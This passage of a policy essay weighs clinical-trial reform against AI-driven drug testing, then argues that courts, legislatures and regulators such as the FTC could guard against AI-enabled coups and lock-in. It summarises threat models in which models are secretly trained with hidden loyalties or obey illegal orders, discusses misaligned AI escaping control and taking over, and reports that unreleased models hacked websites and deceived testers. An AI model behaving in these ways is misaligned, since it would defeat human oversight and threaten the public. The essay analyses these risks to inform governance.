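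Everyday life has changed much less than AI's benchmark scores. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), who builds AI models, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that more advanced AI will not be slow to spread. People who agree often cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe notes, and only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

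The gap could close suddenly in some industries. If AI can do all the work of a law firm or a software company, a new firm built around AI can take customers from the old ones without waiting for them to reorganise. This seriously weakens the comparison with electricity, which could not do all of a company's work. In medicine, however, the new firm would face the same regulator and need the same patients. While METR's measure rose from one hour to 27 hours, rentosertib went from the end of Phase 2 to the first patients in Phase 3.

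### Whether AI could do without trials

A reader of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objected that she was thinking of today's AI. A system smarter than the best researchers might test drugs in extremely accurate simulations or on organs grown from a patient's own cells. If these methods were 100 times faster than trials and predicted their results with 99 per cent certainty, the reader argued, reforming trials would be a waste of effort. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* likewise doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid Amodei's bottlenecks.

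They may be right in the long run, but someone would have to show that the simulations deserve such confidence. A simulator would need to predict about 300 trials without a mistake before anyone could be 95 per cent sure that it is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Waiting for 300 new trials would take years, but developers could instead use old trials whose results the AI had not already read. Drug companies hold plenty of unpublished data, and persuading or requiring them to share it is an ordinary reform. Teslo partly blames scattered data for the length of a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a substitute for counting fractures.

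The law would also have to change. Since 1962, American law has required companies to use well-controlled studies, including studies in people, to prove that a drug works. The FDA has begun to accept simulation for narrower purposes. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) describes draft guidance on using computer models to choose the first dose for humans. Letting a model replace Phase 3 trials would be a far larger step, and regulators would be better prepared to take it if they had already learned to judge such models.

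Reform would still be necessary even if a sufficiently clever AI could persuade regulators to change the rules, and earlier work on reform would have made it happen sooner. Easily persuaded regulators would also be dangerous, since trials exist partly because doctors and patients have so often believed good arguments for treatments that did not work.

Even if AI eventually makes trials unnecessary, faster trials could be especially valuable in the years before it does. A reform worth $1 billion a year at today's rate of discovery is worth $25 billion in total at a 4 per cent discount rate. Suppose transformative AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, produces ten times as many drugs for five years, and then replaces trials. The carry-over factor is then 10 for those five years and 0 afterwards, and the reform is worth about $42 billion. If there is also an even chance that the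 transition goes so badly that nobody benefits from the drugs, the reform is worth $23 billion, slightly less than without AI.

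## Courts, legislatures and regulators: institutions that will decide who controls AI

Faster clinical trials would help people benefit from AI once it arrives. Courts, legislatures and regulators might affect who controls AI and what its controllers can do with it. If so, even someone who cares only about the AI transition has a reason to work on some ordinary institutions.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

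On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out, but he did not do so. Many soldiers moved slowly, crowds got in their way, and within three hours 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, the judges credited the quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

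Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, needs soldiers to hold buildings, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going. All of them can refuse, and plotters have to worry about that beforehand. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader would no longer need these people once AI systems and robots could do their jobs. Courts, legislatures and other formal checks would then have to stop coups that soldiers might once have stopped by refusing to take part.

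If a coup needs ten commanders and each has an 80 per cent chance of going along with it, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent. It may be higher in practice, because commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side is winning. But ten thousand copies of one AI model would probably all respond to an order in the same way. They will all obey illegal orders if the developer has trained the model to do so, or all refuse if the developer has reliably trained it to refuse. The few people who train the model and write its instructions would therefore make a decision that used to belong to thousands.

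Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of government could openly replace officials with AI systems that obey only the head of government. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to that person, and armies and ministries might then buy those models. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade. The suggested remedies include rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the best models among several bodies.

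Someone has to enforce such rules and decide which orders are illegal. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what an AI system should do if it is told to follow both the US Constitution and the president, and the two conflict. A court could answer that question, provided the president had not chosen its judges for their loyalty.

Workers have power over governments because skilled workers make a country rich and strong. Since the industrial revolution, this has given governments selfish reasons to educate people and give them some freedom. If AI did nearly all the work, a strike would achieve little and most tax would come from the owners of data centres and robots. A government might still pay everyone a generous income, but it would lose much less by stopping than it would today. Citizens would have to rely on their votes and on the institutions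 that made those votes count.

### How power could become permanent

Dictatorships usually end because dictators grow old, lose wars or leave successors who want something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to remove most of these causes. An institution run by AI could then pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

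Their argument starts with the claim that digital information can last indefinitely if someone keeps several copies and regularly repairs any that differ from the majority. If each of nine copies has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, most of them will be corrupted in the same year only about once in 80 million years. With 15 copies, this would happen about once in 1.7 trillion years.

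A constitution also needs interpreting, and interpretations change over time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store whole AI systems that understand what its founders wanted. The institution could start a fresh copy whenever a new question arose, and use other copies to check that the systems running the army and police had not changed.

All this assumes that people can build AI that reliably does what they want, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It also assumes that no rival is strong enough to overthrow the institution. The storage calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but one faulty software update could damage them all. Showing that lock-in is technically feasible does not show that anyone will choose it. Karnofsky's series on the most important century relied on lock-in, and he called it one of the series' weakest points in *Weak point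 in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes. He admitted that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy", and at the time he had only Riedel's informal notes to support it. The later report provides much of the missing support on storage but less on politics.

The case for reform does not depend on lock-in lasting trillions of years. One definition collected in *What is lock-in?* counts any feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. For everyone alive today, a ruling party that used AI to stay in power for a century would meet that standard. People who are confident that AI will do as it is told should worry more about this danger than others, because a party could keep power this way only if its AI obeyed it.

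### Small differences before a large shock

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that institutions matter most when a shock arrives, because a shock can turn small differences between countries into enormous ones. The Black Death is one of their main examples. It killed between a third and half of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century, which made workers scarce. English landowners got a law passed to hold wages down, but peasants moved to better employers, rebelled in 1381, and had mostly escaped serfdom by 1500. In eastern Europe, where landlords were slightly better organised and towns slightly weaker, landlords eventually imposed a harsher serfdom than before.

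Historians have good reasons to doubt this account. Eastern serfdom spread mainly in the sixteenth century, well over a hundred years after the plague, when western cities were buying a lot of eastern grain, so trade may explain it better. Parts of the east may also have escaped the worst of the plague. In a 2022 study of old pollen from 261 European sites, Adam Izdebski and colleagues found that farming in Poland kept expanding at a time when the plague is supposed to have killed half the farmers. The small difference that mattered is also easy to identify in hindsight, but a reformer in 1340 could not have guessed that stronger towns in Prussia might help peasants two centuries later.

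Oil provides more recent evidence and, like AI, it gives governments income without requiring many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, oil-rich autocracies have been less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik reported in 2006 that natural resources were associated with slow growth in countries with weak institutions, but not in countries with strong ones. Norway already had an honest civil service and a long history of elections when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the money for later generations.

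Norway's experience supports the idea that a country should improve its institutions before a windfall. But Norway's institutions were far better than those of most oil producers, so its experience provides little evidence on whether a small improvement would be enough.

### The FTC investigates AI companies

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, and since 1938 the agency has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An AI company that advertised its models as safe while hiding dangerous incidents could break this law, even though Congress wrote it without AI in mind.

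The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A senior official described the investigation as industry-wide (BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The news came a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency was also looking at METR, which measures how fast AI is improving.

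On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Unreleased models had hacked websites and behaved deceptively in tests. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

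An old consumer law may affect how companies build the most advanced AI. But it is a poor defence against a coup, because a company could sell a general an army of obedient robots without deceiving him. The FTC, which enforces the law, can also be slow. In 2012 it ordered Facebook to stop misleading users about privacy, and it took until 2019 to fine the company $5 billion for breaking the order.

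The FTC has also lost much of its independence from the president. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of its commissioners, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the decision as a major expansion of presidential control. The same day, the court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, keep their protection from removal.

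The FTC can still restrain AI companies but no longer has much power over a president who wants to use them. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately. A future president could threaten a company with an investigation until it supplied a model that obeyed illegal orders. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, but OpenAI received a subpoena too, and the FTC says it has demanded testimony from people at other companies.

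Congress could restore some of the protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests Congress could take powers back from agencies, require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or require a supermajority that needs minority-party votes. But a president could veto any bill that weakened an agency, and the voting rules would make the FTC slower to act against companies as well as harder to misuse.

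### Whether AI is already weakening institutions

Some legal scholars doubt that civic institutions will be strong enough to control AI, because they think AI is already destroying those institutions. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that the rule of law, universities and a free press depend on people who cooperate, explain their decisions and answer for them. Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes their claim that AI has put these institutions "on death row". They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that they blame AI's design, and think it would do this damage even if nobody misused it.

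Andrew Perlman, a law professor at Suffolk University, published a response in January 2026. He has been optimistic about AI in law since ChatGPT appeared, partly because it could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that poor Americans get too little help or none with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. A review of both papers on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new work, points out that public trust in institutions was already falling year after year. AI cannot have caused the earlier part of that decline.

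Hartzog and Silbey's claim is too sweeping. Lawyers have filed hundreds of documents citing cases that AI had invented, but judges and opposing lawyers caught many of them, which suggests that courts can cope with some kinds of damage. Still, their worry about expertise strengthens the argument about coups. If officials get used to approving whatever an AI system recommends, then long before anyone plans to give an illegal order, a ministry can lose the people who would recognise one.

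### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that advanced AI will be able to solve many problems, so people can leave some of them, such as finding new drugs, until it arrives. But they think preparation has to start early in three kinds of case.

- The problem arises before AI is good enough to solve it. Someone could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control any better AI that followed.
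- The chance to act disappears early. A treaty may take years to negotiate and a judge decades to train, and early rules tend to persist.
- The work affects how soon useful AI becomes available, or who gets to use it. A civil servant who is not allowed to use the best models will get worse advice than the companies that the civil servant regulates.

The chance to share power may also disappear early. Today the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if they develop superintelligence first. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has little reason to make that promise. Similarly, politicians may support limits on presidential power until they expect to win the presidency.

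MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that there may be little time to think. If technology and politics had moved ten times as fast in the twentieth century, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of using the nuclear torpedo. People who have to act quickly mostly have to use the rules and organisations they already have.

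### Three reforms

These criteria favour protecting independent judges. A power grab could come before AI can prevent one, and politicians are most likely to accept limits while they don't know who will benefit. Courts are also easier to damage than to repair. Poland's Law and Justice party took office in November 2015 and controlled the constitutional court by the end of 2016. The government that replaced it in 2023 largely failed to undo the changes in its first two years, because it needed the signature of a president who opposed them.

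Independent judges also have to be quick. Slaughter's case took 15 months to reach a final ruling, and she was out of office for most of that time. South Korea's court removed Yoon less than four months after legislators impeached him. If AI makes politics move faster, an emergency procedure that produces a binding ruling within days could matter as much as how a country chooses its judges. Courts have no army, so their rulings would still matter only if the people or machines with weapons obeyed them.

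Hiring expert staff for regulators also compares well with other reforms, mainly because an agency can do it quickly. The FTC had roughly 1,300 employees in 2024 to cover most of the American economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend higher salaries for specialists in AI policy and information security, and an end to hiring rules that reject skilled people without formal qualifications. The FTC would still need experts if AI could read 50,000 pages of company documents better than any official, which may happen soon. To investigate Anthropic, it would be using a model from Anthropic or one of its competitors, and would need people who could tell whether the model had missed something. These experts would be much less useful if the agency's leader ignored them.

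A change of voting system looks much weaker. New Zealand is one of the few established democracies to have replaced its system in recent decades, and the process took ten years. A royal commission recommended proportional representation in 1986, voters approved it in 1993, and the first election under it took place in 1996. Proportional representation usually forces parties to share power, which might make it harder for one leader to capture the state, but Germany's proportional system did not stop Hitler in the early 1930s.

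The table gives the chance that each reform would take effect before transformative AI arrives, using the same yearly chances of arrival as in the Jones Act example. The ten-year figure for a new voting system comes from New Zealand, and the other two times are guesses.

| Reform | Time to take effect | 3% yearly chance of transformative AI | 20% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring experts for a regulator | 1 year | 97% | 80% | 30% |
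| A law protecting judges | 3 years | 91% | 51% | 3% |
| A new voting system | 10 years | 74% | 11% | under 1% |

These figures assume that the reform succeeds, which is especially optimistic for a change to the voting system. British voters rejected a milder change by more than two to one in 2011. The figures may also be too high for all three reforms because a power grab could happen before AI has transformed the rest of society. They may be too low for a country where a campaign is already close to winning, since most of the ten years may be over. If AI preserved whatever voting system existed when it arrived, even an 11 per cent chance of having a better one could be valuable.

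### Whether to work on AI directly instead

Someone who wants safer AI may still see general reform as a slow and crowded way to get it. Candidates, parties and other groups spent nearly $16 billion on the 2024 American federal elections. Another $10 million would have raised that by less than 0.1 per cent, but it could double the funding of a field that now receives $10 million. Funding democracy in general is therefore a poor way for most donors to influence AI.

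Narrower work is much less crowded. Few people are working out who should be allowed to give orders to military AI, or how a court could check that a model had no hidden loyalties. This is arguably AI work rather than ordinary reform, because nobody would need it if AI did not exist. But the people best placed to do it include constitutional lawyers, military lawyers and former legislative staff, who could use what they already know. Most of them would have to start again to do technical research. The FTC investigation also suggests that general laws can be useful in ways nobody planned, although this does little to help a donor choose which one to improve.

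A more basic reply is that misaligned AI would ignore institutions. A system that had escaped human control and could defeat an army would not obey a judge. That is a good reason to keep working on alignment, but institutions can still make such an escape less likely by requiring tests, punishing companies for hiding failures and stopping governments from giving untested systems control of weapons.

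Courts, legislatures and regulators might also reduce the risk of AI takeover by preventing human coups. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that people who seize power with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power itself, because they would have to trust AI with force and could not easily use other people to control it. The same commenter conceded that if AI took over a country and then handed power back to the plotters, this would be evidence that alignment was working. But nobody would want to test alignment this way, and rules that make human coups harder would reduce the risk of both human coups and AI takeover.

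The argument does not support most ordinary reforms. A better bus service or a cheaper way to ship propane to Puerto Rico will hardly affect who controls AI, so it has to be worth its cost for other reasons. Even reforms of government can backfire. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove the red tape that stops officials from using advanced AI, so that public bodies can keep up with companies, but Davidson and colleagues fear that leaders will replace those officials with AI that never refuses orders. A government could try to address both concerns by giving every official an AI assistant while keeping the rule that several officials must sign an order before anyone carries it out.
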